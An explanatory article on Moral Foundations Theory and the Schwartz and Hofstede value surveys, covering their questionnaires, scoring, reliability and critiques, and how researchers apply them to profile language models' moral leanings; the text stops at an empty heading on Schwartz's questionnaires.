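# Moral Foundations Theory and the Schwartz and Hofstede Value Surveys as Measures of Language Models' Morals

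## What a moral profile is, and three tests with similar names

Moral Foundations Theory and Schwartz's theory of basic values are psychological frameworks for describing what people care about. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph and Jesse Graham developed Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral judgments by the kind of concern behind them, such as care or loyalty. The Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the theory of basic values, which sorts the broad goals that guide a person's choices, such as security or benevolence. Each framework has its own questionnaires. Since at least 2022, researchers have also given these questionnaires to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and treated the answers as a description of the model's morals.

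Graham, Haidt and Nosek's *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008) opens with the item "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally". Respondents rate how relevant this is to deciding whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). In the newer Schwartz questionnaires, respondents read a brief portrait of a person. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024), a study of six language models, used a portrait of someone to whom it is important "to take care of people he/she is close to". Respondents rate their resemblance to the person from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me).

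A high rating on the suffering item raises the model's score for care, and researchers take it as a sign that the model treats harm as a moral matter. A high rating on the portrait raises the score for benevolence less directly. *Human Values Scale (ESS)*, a guide by the German institute GESIS to a 21-portrait version, explains that researchers infer people's values from the portraits in which they recognise themselves. A language model has no family or friends to look after, so its answer can at most show which kind of person its output resembles.

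The two items sound alike, but moral foundations items concern what a respondent condemns or finds morally relevant, while Schwartz items concern what a respondent finds important. A surgeon may think cruelty is the worst wrong and still put professional success ahead of everything else in life. Some of Schwartz's values, such as pleasure and achievement, are not moral concerns in the ordinary sense.

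A moral profile is a set of scores showing how much weight a respondent gives to each of several moral concerns or values. For example, *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) adds up six answers to score each foundation from 6 to 36. Its sample of 1,282 Norwegians averaged 26.7 on care, 27.0 on fairness, 21.6 on loyalty, 22.0 on authority and 20.0 on purity. Gemma 4, a small model from Google, scored 33.0 on care and 33.3 on fairness but was close to the Norwegians on the other three. Both profiles are higher on care and fairness than on the other foundations, but the gap is about twice as wide for Gemma 4.

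None of this requires a view on whether a model has a conscience. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing on models, treats such scores as systematic patterns in output and makes no claim about an inner state.

### Why researchers profile models

Much of the interest in foundations profiles is political, because they roughly indicate a person's politics. In American samples, liberals put most weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weight all five foundations more evenly. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) used profiles this way to study Google's PaLM and versions of GPT-3. With no political prompt, most of these models gave answers closest to those of politically conservative people.

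Two years later, Kirgis (2025) found the opposite lean in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*. In that study, 21 models rated 116 short scenes, most of them of wrongdoing. On average, the models judged breaches of care and fairness more harshly than a sample of Americans had, and breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The two studies used different models and different tests, so we can't tell from them whether models moved to the left or the change of test caused the difference.

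Researchers also use profiles to compare companies' models and to look for cultural slant. Kirgis found that models from the same company tended to cluster, and that OpenAI's stood apart by rating disloyalty mildly. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) used the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire and found that models built in China carry values closer to American than to Chinese ones.

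A moral profile can also be used to check what training has done to a model. Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text from books, articles and websites, and learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. The result, called a base model, can continue a text but doesn't reliably follow requests. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of requests with suitable responses. Next, in training on human preferences, people compare alternative responses, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind more likely.

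Any of these stages could affect a model's moral profile. The pretraining text contains its writers' opinions, and the people who compare responses have their own preferences, as do the companies that instruct them. Abdulhai and colleagues found that a GPT-3 version that OpenAI had probably trained on human feedback differed more from human samples than the previous version did. Kirgis found that each company's larger, more capable models differed more from people than its smaller ones did. Kirgis thought the clustering by company was consistent with an effect of instruction and preference training but had no way to test this. A test would require giving the same questionnaire to one model before and after each stage.

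Pretraining also creates a different problem, because the questionnaires and their results are on the public web. The self-scoring sheet of the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* includes the average totals of politically moderate Americans and a note on how liberals and conservatives differ from them. A model trained on that page could reproduce a typical human profile from memory.

### Schwartz Value Survey, Values Survey Module, World Values Survey

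Three instruments in this literature have names that are easy to mix up. Of these, only the Schwartz Value Survey belongs to Schwartz's theory, and it is older than that theory's portrait questionnaires.

| Test | Origin | What it describes | What the respondent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey (SVS) | Shalom Schwartz | A person's values | Rates 57 named values as guiding principles in life |
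| Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) | Shalom Schwartz | A person's values | Rates how similar he or she is to the people in the portraits |
| Values Survey Module (VSM 2013) | Geert Hofstede | Differences between national cultures | Answers 24 questions, the first of them about an ideal job |
| World Values Survey (WVS) | An international network of social scientists | Public opinion in more than 100 societies | Answers up to 290 questions on religion, migration, ethics and more |

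The Values Survey Module comes from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch scholar of organisations who compared IBM employees across countries. Hofstede (2013), in *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies*, explains that "module" meant a set of questions that other researchers could insert into their own cross-cultural surveys. Researchers use the answers to calculate a country's position on six dimensions, such as individualism.

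Hofstede's survey also differs from Schwartz's in what it can compare. Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module*, the official page for the test, rules out using it to compare individuals and says it is "not a personality questionnaire". It works only for comparing samples that come from two or more societies and match in everything but culture. People may calculate their own scores, but the result would mix the culture they grew up in with their own personality, with no way to separate the two.

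The reason is that the dimensions were derived from country averages. Average answers to two questions can rise and fall together across countries even when, within each country, people who rate one highly are no more likely to rate the other highly. A score based on that pattern describes countries and has no equivalent for individuals. *Are Individual-Level and Country-Level Value Structures Different?* (2010) notes that Hofstede found four value dimensions among countries and no matching ones among individuals. Schwartz analysed individuals and countries separately and found a different set of values for each.

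Schwartz's theory is the main alternative to Moral Foundations Theory for measuring individual priorities. Both produce a profile for a single respondent, which Hofstede's module does not, and both measure some of the same values, such as concern for others and respect for tradition.

The names are harder to keep apart in research on language models, because it uses all three instruments. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in models, lists a study in which Zhang and Han gave the full Schwartz Value Survey to 30 models. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) used Hofstede's module and supplied a simulated identity with each question. A summary on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website misnames the same module "Hofstede's Value Survey Model", which is closer to the name of Schwartz's survey. A reader who sees only "value survey" in an abstract has to check whose survey it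 was before comparing numbers.

Even when a paper names a theory, it may not have used that theory's own test. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports Schwartz's ten values for 106 models, but its questions came from the World Values Survey. The researchers marked each question as counting for or against one or more of the ten values, then added or subtracted the answers accordingly. This method may be sensible, but its results depend on how the questions were marked and are not interchangeable with scores from Schwartz's own questionnaires.

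### Rating scales and reliability

All of these tests depend heavily on rating scales, on which the respondent picks one of a few ordered, usually numbered answers. The scales differ in length and direction. The Schwartz Value Survey runs from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance), according to Schwartz's *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021). In Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), 1 means "of utmost importance" and 5 means of very little or no importance.

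Some people rate nearly everything highly, which raises all their scores without showing which values matter most to them. Schwartz considers relative priorities more useful than raw scores in most research, because behaviour depends on trade-offs between values. Researchers therefore often subtract a respondent's average rating from each value score, which is called centring.

Reliability is how far a test gives the same result when someone repeats it or changes something trivial. A common measure in human samples is Cronbach's alpha, which shows whether the items meant for one score rise and fall together across respondents. For a score made of k items,

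α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

Alpha is 0 when the items are unrelated, because the variance of the total then equals the sum of the item variances. It approaches 1 when the items rise and fall together, because the total then varies far more than that sum. Schwartz reports an average alpha of .61 over the ten values for the Schwartz Value Survey and .77 for the newest portrait questionnaire. Among the Norwegians whom Andersen and Dichas used for comparison, alphas for the five foundations ranged from .62 to .72. These figures are middling, so when a language model's scores vary, the model may not be the source of all the variation.

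Alpha requires many respondents who differ from one another, and a single model is only one respondent. Andersen and Dichas put each item to the model in a fresh conversation, and they acknowledge that their set-up could not show whether a model's answers are consistent with one another in the way people's are. Repeating the test can also be uninformative, because a model given the same prompt, with no randomness in word choice, should produce the same answer again.

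Trivial changes are the harder test. Andersen and Dichas reversed the scale, so that 1 stood for the high end, and converted the answers back afterwards. They also checked the responses to two control items with obvious answers. One of these, in the English questionnaire, is whether someone "was good at math", which should have no bearing on right and wrong. Qwen3-8B had a 99% chance of passing this check with the usual scale and a 30% chance with the reversed one. Only the digits had changed, which suggests that the model was responding to their position rather than their meaning.

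### Validity

Validity is how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. A test can be reliable without being valid. Three of the six models that Andersen and Dichas tested failed the control items even in the usual order. Their answers were flat or middling and depended little on the items' content, but such answers can average out to a fairly human-looking profile. A researcher who looked only at the averages might have called those models well aligned with Norwegians.

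Convergent validity means that different tests of the same thing agree. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire mostly contains general principles, while the Moral Foundations Vignettes describe concrete acts. A respondent who puts care first on one should also put it first on the other. Kirgis notes that Nunes and colleagues (2024) gave both tests to language models and found significant inconsistencies between the two sets of results.

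The other kind is agreement with real behaviour. An employer who uses a personality test wants the scores to predict how people do the job. For a language model, the equivalent is whether a high care score goes with different advice or decisions on tasks other than questionnaires.

Psychologists have gathered evidence of both kinds for people, but it does not automatically apply to models. The underlying worry is whether "values" or "personality" means the same thing in a model as in a person, which Ye and colleagues call construct equivalence. They describe an unsettled debate over whether such tests detect meaningful patterns in models or only a sophisticated imitation of how people answer.

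### When two tests disagree

Ye and colleagues conclude from studies using Schwartz's values that models tend to give high priority to conformity and security, as well as to concern for others. Kirgis found that models take breaches of authority and loyalty less seriously than people do. Models therefore seem to value order highly on one test but care less about it than people do on the other. This could mean that one of the tests is wrong, that they measure different things, or that models have no stable profile to measure.

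The findings may not actually conflict. Kirgis compared models with people, whereas a Schwartz profile can rank a model's values against each other. A model could rank security high among its own values and still care less about authority than the average American. Someone can also want a safe and orderly life without condemning a girl who takes her father's car after curfew, one of the scenes Kirgis used. We can check this explanation against the scores of people who have taken both tests. If the same gap appears there, it probably comes from the tests and tells us little about models.

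If people show no such gap, one of the tests may be failing specifically on models, perhaps because its items assume the respondent has a family, a country or a body. The model's behaviour would then help show which test is failing, provided that only one set of scores predicts that behaviour.

The most troubling possibility for this research is that models have no stable moral profile, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that recovered the foundations from a model's internal activations, which suggests that the network does represent these categories to some extent. It also cites work in which models adapted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the user. A network could well distinguish loyalty from care without giving either a fixed weight. If rewording the instructions changes a model's scores as much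 as switching tests does, that instability is enough to explain why the tests disagree.

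## How Moral Foundations Theory measures a person's morality

Moral Foundations Theory began as an attempt to explain why moral codes differ so much around the world yet share a few recurring themes. In *Intuitive ethics*, Haidt and Joseph (2004) surveyed five works: two on what all cultures share, two on how cultures differ, and one on the building blocks of morality in other primates. They listed the situations that each author said people or chimpanzees react to with clear approval or disapproval, then counted how many authors mentioned each one. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five works. Haidt and Joseph added purity because many traditional moral codes regulate food, sex and the handling of corpses.

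In 2004, Haidt and Joseph listed loyalty among the virtues that go with hierarchy. Haidt and Graham (2007), in *When morality opposes justice*, treated it as a separate foundation, which brought the number of foundations to five.

### The theory's four claims

In *Moral Foundations Theory*, Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013) reduced the theory to four claims and accepted that it would have to be abandoned if any proved false.

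One claim is that people are born prepared to learn some moral lessons more easily than others. The chapter compares this to an experiment with young rhesus monkeys that had shown no fear of snakes. After watching a video of an adult monkey reacting fearfully to a plastic snake, they feared it too. They didn't learn to fear plastic flowers from a video of a monkey reacting to them in the same way. By analogy, children would need little teaching to want revenge on someone who cheats them, but a lot of teaching to love their enemies.

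Culture then shapes how this preparation develops. A girl in a traditional Hindu household bows to elders, guests and gods so often that deference becomes automatic. A girl in a secular American household gets no such practice and may grow up with little feeling for rank, although, according to the theory, both girls started equally ready to learn it.

The theory also holds that moral judgment usually starts with a quick feeling of approval or disapproval, and that reasoning comes afterwards, mostly to defend the judgment to other people. Haidt and Joseph describe American students who immediately felt disgust at a story about eating one's dead pet dog but struggled to say what was wrong with it.

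The remaining claim is that morality has several foundations, because our ancestors faced several recurring social problems. This went against Lawrence Kohlberg, the psychologist who founded modern moral psychology and thought that all moral development led towards justice. The theory does not depend on a particular number of foundations. The 2013 chapter instead proposes five criteria for a candidate:

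- People condemn others for violating it, even when the violation does not affect them.
- They react to violations quickly and with feeling.
- The concern appears in most cultures.
- Infants or other primates show signs of it.
- There is a plausible account of how it evolved.

Care meets all of these criteria. The researchers knew of no evidence for sanctity from infants or other primates, so the case that it is innate was weaker.

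### What each foundation covers

| Foundation | Typical violation | Problem it may have evolved to solve | What can trigger it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Cruelty, neglect of the vulnerable | Protecting children | Baby seals, cartoon characters |
| Fairness | Cheating, unjust treatment | Gaining from cooperation with a partner | Marital infidelity, a broken vending machine |
| Loyalty | Betrayal of one's group | Forming coalitions that hold together | Sports teams, nations |
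| Authority | Disobedience, disrespect | Getting along within a hierarchy | Bosses, respected professionals |
| Sanctity (purity) | Degrading the body or something sacred | Avoiding infectious disease | Sexual behaviour that a community considers deviant |

Care and fairness are the individualizing foundations, because they protect individuals. Loyalty, authority and sanctity are the binding foundations, because they hold groups together. This grouping is slightly imprecise. For example, someone who treats their body as sacred may be following a sanctity rule that has no obvious connection with any group.

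The idea of adding liberty to the foundations came from a competition. In 2007 the theory's developers offered $1,000 to anyone who could demonstrate a new foundation or show that an existing one should be removed. According to the chapter *Moral Foundations Theory*, nobody won the full prize, but the psychologist John Jost received $500 for pointing out that the list lacked concerns about liberty and oppression. Domination violates liberty, as when a bully or a government restricts what others may do. Haidt proposed liberty as a sixth foundation in 2012. The vignettes have a liberty score, but neither version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire does.

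The later change to fairness has had more effect on measurement. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) replaced fairness with two foundations, equality and proportionality. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes most of the societies that psychologists have studied.) Equality is the concern that people get the same treatment, say and share. Proportionality is the concern that rewards and punishments match effort, merit or guilt. If four friends run a market stall and one does most of the work, splitting the takings into quarters would satisfy equality, while paying the hard worker more would satisfy proportionality. A person can want both to reward merit and to reduce inequality, so the two foundations are not opposite ends of one scale.

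### The three instruments

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) has two parts, each with three scored items per foundation. In the relevance part, respondents give 0-to-5 ratings like the one for emotional suffering. In the agreement part, they rate statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue" from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

If moral judgment is mostly intuitive, people may not know which considerations drive theirs. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) concede this in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* and describe relevance ratings as people's theories about their own judgment. Agreement items get closer to an actual judgment, but the answers can also reflect things other than a person's morals. For instance, people may disagree with a loyalty statement about pride in their country's history because of what they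 know about that history.

The revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2, drops the two-part format. Respondents rate how well each of 36 statements describes them or their opinions, from 1 (does not describe me at all) to 5 (describes me extremely well). Six statements measure each of six foundations: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. One care statement is that caring for people who have suffered is an important virtue. An equality statement is that the world would be better if everyone made the same amount of money.

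In 2015, the political scientist Scott Clifford and colleagues published the Moral Foundations Vignettes (MFV), a set of one-sentence descriptions of acts that respondents imagine seeing. In one loyalty vignette, a man leaves his family's business to work for its main competitor. Respondents rate each act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and their score for a foundation is the average of their ratings for its vignettes.

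A high loyalty score therefore means slightly different things on the three tests. The MFQ combines what people say they take into account with what they endorse, the MFQ-2 measures only what they endorse, and the vignettes measure how strongly they condemn disloyalty. Someone who values loyalty but is slow to blame others could score high on the questionnaires and low on the vignettes.

### A worked example

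Suppose a respondent called Ana gives these answers to the MFQ's care and loyalty items, which are shortened here.

| Care item | Ana | Loyalty item | Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone suffered emotionally | 4 | An action showed love of country | 1 |
| Someone cared for a vulnerable person | 5 | Someone betrayed his or her group | 3 |
| Someone was cruel | 5 | Someone showed a lack of loyalty | 3 |
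| Compassion is the most crucial virtue | 4 | I am proud of my country's history | 2 |
| Hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst acts | 4 | Be loyal to family even when they have done wrong | 2 |
| Killing a human being can never be right | 2 | Being a team player matters more than self-expression | 1 |
| **Average** | **4.0** | **Average** | **2.0** |

The care answers add up to 24 and the loyalty answers to 12, and dividing by six gives the averages. Suppose Ana also averages 3.5 on fairness, 2.5 on authority and 1.5 on sanctity. Then

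individualizing mean = (4.0 + 3.5) / 2 = 3.75

binding mean = (2.0 + 2.5 + 1.5) / 3 = 2.0

and the gap between them is 1.75 points. The self-scoring sheet of the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* gives totals for the average politically moderate American of 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for sanctity. In averages per item, this is an individualizing mean of 3.4, a binding mean of 2.5 and a gap of 0.9. Ana leans towards the individualizing foundations about twice as strongly as the moderates do.

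A respondent can score high on every foundation, because respondents never have to choose between care and loyalty and the standard scoring does not include centring. A second respondent, Ben, who answers 5 to everything, gets 5.0 on all five foundations and a gap of zero. Someone who answers 1 to everything also gets a gap of zero. Both would appear to weight the foundations evenly, which is the pattern researchers associate with conservatives, when they may only have a habit of picking the same number.

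The two control items catch some of these people. Ben would fail, because he rated being good at maths as extremely relevant to right and wrong. A respondent who gave 5 to the thirty real items and 0 to the maths item would pass. In their first study, Graham, Haidt and Nosek used a similar check, an item on whether someone believed in astrology. The 65 people who failed it had higher averages on all five foundations than everyone else, and their answers varied less.

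Other tests do force a choice between foundations. *Moral Foundations Theory* describes one in which respondents see two violations, each of a different foundation, and quickly pick the worse one. Such a test shows which foundations matter more to someone, but not how much they care about morality overall.

### Liberals and conservatives

In four studies, Graham and colleagues found, as they had predicted, that American liberals favour care and fairness while conservatives weight all five foundations more evenly. This finding made the theory famous.

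The first study gave an early relevance scale, with three items per foundation, to 1,613 adult volunteers from a research website, including 902 liberals and 264 conservatives. Liberals rated care and fairness as more relevant than conservatives did, and conservatives rated loyalty, authority and sanctity as more relevant. Politics still predicted the score on every foundation after the researchers controlled for age, gender, income and education. A difference of one standard deviation in politics went with a difference of .16 to .34 standard deviations in the score, depending on the foundation.

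The differences were larger when 2,212 Americans responded to moral statements. Liberals scored higher on care (coefficient −.32) and fairness (−.43), while conservatives scored higher on loyalty (.67), authority (.62) and sanctity (.57). However, responses to the loyalty statements were only weakly consistent with one another (alpha = .24).

In the third study, volunteers said how much someone would have to pay them to do things like kick a dog in the head or renounce their citizenship, with "never for any amount of money" as the top answer. Among the 6,619 who placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, conservatives demanded much more money to violate the binding foundations. But once the researchers allowed for religious attendance and other factors, conservatives were also very slightly less willing to violate care and fairness, which contradicted the prediction. After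 seeing this result, the researchers suggested that conservatives are more reluctant to trade away any moral rule, which may be right.

For the fourth study, the team counted moral words in 69 sermons from Unitarian churches, which are liberal, and 34 from Southern Baptist churches, which are conservative. Care words made up 0.44% of the Unitarian sermons and 0.26% of the Baptist ones, while authority words made up 0.46% of the Unitarian sermons and 0.98% of the Baptist ones. Contrary to the prediction, the Unitarians used more than twice as many loyalty words. The predicted pattern appeared only when raters read the most telling words in context, because Unitarians often used words like "group" and "individual" without endorsing group loyalty. Jeremy Frimer (2020) later repeated the word counts on much larger sets of texts, and only 30% of the original results replicated, with effects about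 38 times smaller on average.

The questionnaire result is much better supported. *Moral Foundations Theory* reports the same pattern in a representative American sample and in volunteers from 12 parts of the world. Among 80,322 Americans, conservatism correlated −.35 with care, −.44 with fairness and .58 with sanctity. In East Asia the correlations were −.19, −.24 and .42. These volunteers all answered in English on one American academic website, as Atari and colleagues point out, so the East Asian figures may poorly represent most people there.

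In the 2009 data, people across the political spectrum rated care and fairness as very relevant, and liberals on average did not dismiss the binding foundations as irrelevant. Haidt and Graham's claim that justice makes up half of the moral world for liberals and only a fifth for conservatives suggests a sharper divide than these ratings show. It is also uncertain whether moral foundations shape politics or politics shapes them. Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019) followed the same people over time and found that their politics predicted their later foundation scores, while foundation scores did not predict later politics, so people may partly adopt the moral concerns of their political side.

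### Do the answers fit five foundations?

If the MFQ measures five separate concerns, people's answers to the six care items should correlate more strongly with each other than with their answers to the loyalty items. Researchers test this with factor analysis, in which they specify a model of which items belong together and check its fit, meaning how closely it reproduces the correlations in the data.

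Graham, Haidt and Nosek found that a five-factor model fitted better than models with one, two or three factors. That model could still fit poorly, and Atari and colleagues, who include Haidt and Graham, acknowledge that in several later studies it fell well short of the usual thresholds for good fit.

Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, looked for a better model in five studies with 11,496 participants. Care and fairness stayed the same, but the three binding foundations became five: purity, sanctity, loyalty to clan, loyalty to country, and a narrower version of authority that concerned hierarchy. They also found a general factor across all the items, which may reflect some people's tendency to agree with everything. Individualizing and binding remained as two broader groups above the specific foundations, so comparing the mean scores of these groups is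 better supported than making a claim about authority alone.

Reliability is a related problem. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, a study of Dutch translations, reports an alpha below .53 for every foundation on the 20-item short form. Each foundation's score is an average of four answers, and it is noisy because those answers are only loosely related. Atari and colleagues note that the care and fairness scores are especially unreliable in most populations outside the West.

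Even if the items group similarly in two countries, average scores can be compared only if people who care equally about loyalty, for example, answer the loyalty items in the same way in both. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. Without it, a difference in averages may come from the items. Iurino and Saucier (2020) tested the short form in 27 countries and concluded that it lacked the invariance needed for such comparisons. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reached the opposite conclusion about the five factors, using data from 30 societies. Because these large studies disagree, a gap between two countries' average MFQ scores is weak evidence of a moral difference, especially if the gap is small.

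### What the 2023 revision changed

The theory's developers responded to these criticisms with a new questionnaire. Some critics had complained that the theory left out equality, and others that it left out proportionality. Part of the problem was that the old fairness items mention rights, justice, equal treatment and rich children's inheritances, but not reward for effort, so a person who thinks fairness means getting what you earn had little to agree with.

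Atari and colleagues developed the MFQ-2 in three studies, with 3,360 people from five populations, 3,902 from 19 and 1,410 from three. They tested it in local languages, whereas the researchers who validated the original questionnaire had relied heavily on English-speaking visitors to one website. They report that the MFQ-2 showed good reliability and validity across cultures, and that in the third study it predicted other measures better than the original did.

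Splitting fairness into equality and proportionality shows that the apparent liberal lead on fairness was at least partly a lead on equality. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) reports that liberals scored higher on care and equality, while conservatives scored higher on proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The split also makes the individualizing mean ambiguous, because averaging care, equality and proportionality combines two concerns that liberals favour with one that conservatives favour. Researchers who report an individualizing score from the MFQ-2 need to state whether it includes proportionality.

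Most of the favourable evidence so far comes from the team that built the test. The team noted as a limitation that its participants had enough education to complete an online survey. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 in the Turkish context* (2024), one of the outside checks, examines how MFQ-2 scores relate to moral behaviour and compares the revised theory with a rival, morality as cooperation.

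### Harm and cooperation as rival accounts

Some critics think the theory divides morality in the wrong way, an objection that better items would not answer. The psychologist Kurt Gray and colleagues argued in 2012 that all moral judgment is about harm, and Gray and Chelsea Schein later developed the idea into a full theory. In their view, people recognise a wrong by matching it to a template in which someone intentionally makes a victim suffer, and loyalty and sanctity are just areas in which people perceive harm. The writer Sam Harris similarly argued that believers object to desecrating a Qur'an because they expect harm to follow, in this life or the next.

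*Moral Foundations Theory* replies that this stretches "harm" to cover anything a person thinks is bad, and that a single process can't explain some of the evidence. In one experiment, intention mattered a great deal when people judged an assault but much less when they judged incest. It is hard to see why intention would matter less for incest if both judgments came from the template of an intentional agent and a suffering victim.

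That result shows that people handle the two kinds of case differently, which counts against the strict version of Gray's view. It doesn't show that people who condemn incest see no victim. The disagreement is over whether people condemn an act because they perceive harm, or condemn it first and then look for a victim. The MFQ can't settle this, because someone may agree that disgusting acts are wrong "even if no one is harmed" and still feel that such acts damage a person's character or community. If Gray is right, the scores still measure which kinds of act a person objects to, but they aren't evidence of separate moral systems in the mind.

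The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry also divides morality into several parts, but in his theory, morality as cooperation, each part solves a particular problem of cooperation. This gives seven kinds of moral behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property. Moral Foundations Theory has no separate foundation for family, bravery or property. It does have one for sanctity, which Curry's theory leaves out because avoiding disease is not a form of cooperation.

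The developers of Moral Foundations Theory had already said their list was incomplete. Ownership was another of the $500 entries in their competition, and they called it a good candidate. Their openness to additions answers the complaint about gaps, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any omission can be treated as a future foundation. Curry's list has the advantage of following from a principle. The data on family also favour Curry. The MFQ combines standing by one's relatives and pride in one's country into a single loyalty score, but Zakharin and Bates found that loyalty to clan and loyalty to country are distinct.

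Sanctity is harder for Curry's theory of cooperation to account for, because many people treat rules about food, sex and the body as moral. The theory has to explain those rules as something else, such as signs of group membership, or leave them out of morality.

Neither questionnaire is clearly better at predicting what people do. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* used the MFQ in two studies and Curry's questionnaire in a third, and found that overall, people's general moral values predicted their behavior poorly.

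## How Schwartz's surveys measure a person's values

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Someone who values security, for example, will look for it in a job, a neighbourhood and a government. An attitude is narrower because it concerns one thing, such as a tax or a politician. A value also differs from a personality trait, because a person can prize creativity without being creative.

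Schwartz derives the values from three requirements of human life: individuals have biological needs, people have to coordinate with each other, and groups have to survive. Conformity, for example, comes from the need to coordinate and the need for groups to survive, because people who act on every impulse hurt one another. Self-direction comes from the individual's need for mastery and from the need for some independence in dealing with others. Since these requirements exist everywhere, Schwartz expected people in all cultures to recognise these values.

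The original theory sorts ten basic values into four higher-order groups. Openness to change opposes conservation, and self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence, which means putting other people's interests above one's own. The last column shows how a 2012 revision divided some of the values.

| Basic value | Higher-order group | Goal | Narrower values since 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Openness to change | Thinking and acting independently | Thought, action |
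| Stimulation | Openness to change | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Not divided |
| Hedonism | Between openness to change and self-enhancement | Pleasure | Not divided |
| Achievement | Self-enhancement | Success by society's standards | Not divided |
| Power | Self-enhancement | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance, resources |
| Security | Conservation | Safety and stability for oneself and society | Personal, societal |
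| Conformity | Conservation | Not upsetting people or breaking norms | Rules, interpersonal |
| Tradition | Conservation | Keeping cultural and religious customs | Not divided |
| Benevolence | Self-transcendence | The welfare of people one is close to | Caring, dependability |
| Universalism | Self-transcendence | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern, nature, tolerance |

Schwartz looked for gaps in his list of values, although no test can prove that such a list is complete. Researchers in 18 countries added as many as six values that they thought the survey had missed in their own culture. The additions correlated with the existing values as expected and did not point to an eleventh basic value.

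### The value circle

Acting on one value usually helps a person pursue some of their other values and gets in the way of others. A lawyer who works every weekend to become a partner is pursuing achievement. Becoming a partner would also bring authority over colleagues, which serves the value of power. But the work leaves the lawyer less time to help a friend, which would be a way of acting on benevolence.

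Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle to show these relations. Neighbouring values are compatible, and two values conflict more the further apart they are. The circle follows the order of the table, and the last value, universalism, sits next to the first, self-direction. In the original drawing, tradition and conformity share a segment because both put social expectations before personal wishes, and tradition lies further from the centre because it conflicts more strongly with openness.

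The circle specifies only the order of the values, and the distances between them may be unequal. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, therefore warn that two values drawn directly opposite each other are not necessarily the pair that conflicts most. People can also pursue conflicting values at different times, for instance by being competitive at work and generous at home.

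If the theory is right, neighbouring values should have similar correlations with any outside variable, such as age or a kind of behaviour. The correlations should fall steadily in both directions around the circle, from the highest to the lowest. Schwartz reports the following correlations, among others. The age figures come from about 35,000 people in 20 countries, and the cooperation figures from 90 people in Israel who played a game for money.

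| Value, in circle order | Correlation with age | Correlation with cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | −.08 | .06 |
| Stimulation | −.37 | −.08 |
| Hedonism | −.33 | −.18 |
| Achievement | −.26 | −.19 |
| Power | −.09 | −.37 |
| Security | .26 | −.08 |
| Conformity | .32 | .01 |
| Tradition | .33 | .12 |
| Benevolence | .13 | .38 |
| Universalism | .15 | .32 |

The age correlations peak at tradition and fall in both directions towards stimulation, except that benevolence and universalism are very slightly out of order. The cooperation figures fit the prediction exactly, falling in both directions from benevolence to power. With only 90 players, each cooperation figure could easily be off by .1 or more, so the perfect order is probably partly due to luck.

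In the game, each player divided money between themselves and an unidentified member of their group. Players cooperated by giving up a little of their own possible gain so that the other player got as much as possible. Among players above the median on benevolence and below it on power, 87% cooperated, compared with between 35% and 43% in each of the other three combinations. Players who valued benevolence highly were thus much less likely to cooperate if they also valued power highly. Trade-offs like this led Schwartz to study whole profiles of values instead of one value at a time.

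### From ten values to nineteen

Schwartz had always described the circle as continuous, like a colour wheel, with the ten values as convenient but arbitrary divisions. By 2012 some of the divisions looked too broad. For example, a study in Italy, Spain and Germany separated two parts of security and found a difference that a single score would have hidden. People who cared about a stable society tended to think that immigration had bad consequences, while concern for personal safety did not predict this view.

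The 2012 version has 19 values. It divided six of the ten values into 13 narrower ones, kept the other four, and added face and humility. Face, the wish to protect one's public image and avoid humiliation, lies on the border between power and security. Humility, which the older questionnaires had counted as part of tradition, lies on the border between conservation and self-transcendence.

Researchers can still combine the narrower values into the original ten or the four groups. Two papers may therefore have used the same questionnaire even if one reports ten values and the other reports nineteen, but the older questionnaires can't provide separate scores for all nineteen.

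### The three questionnaires

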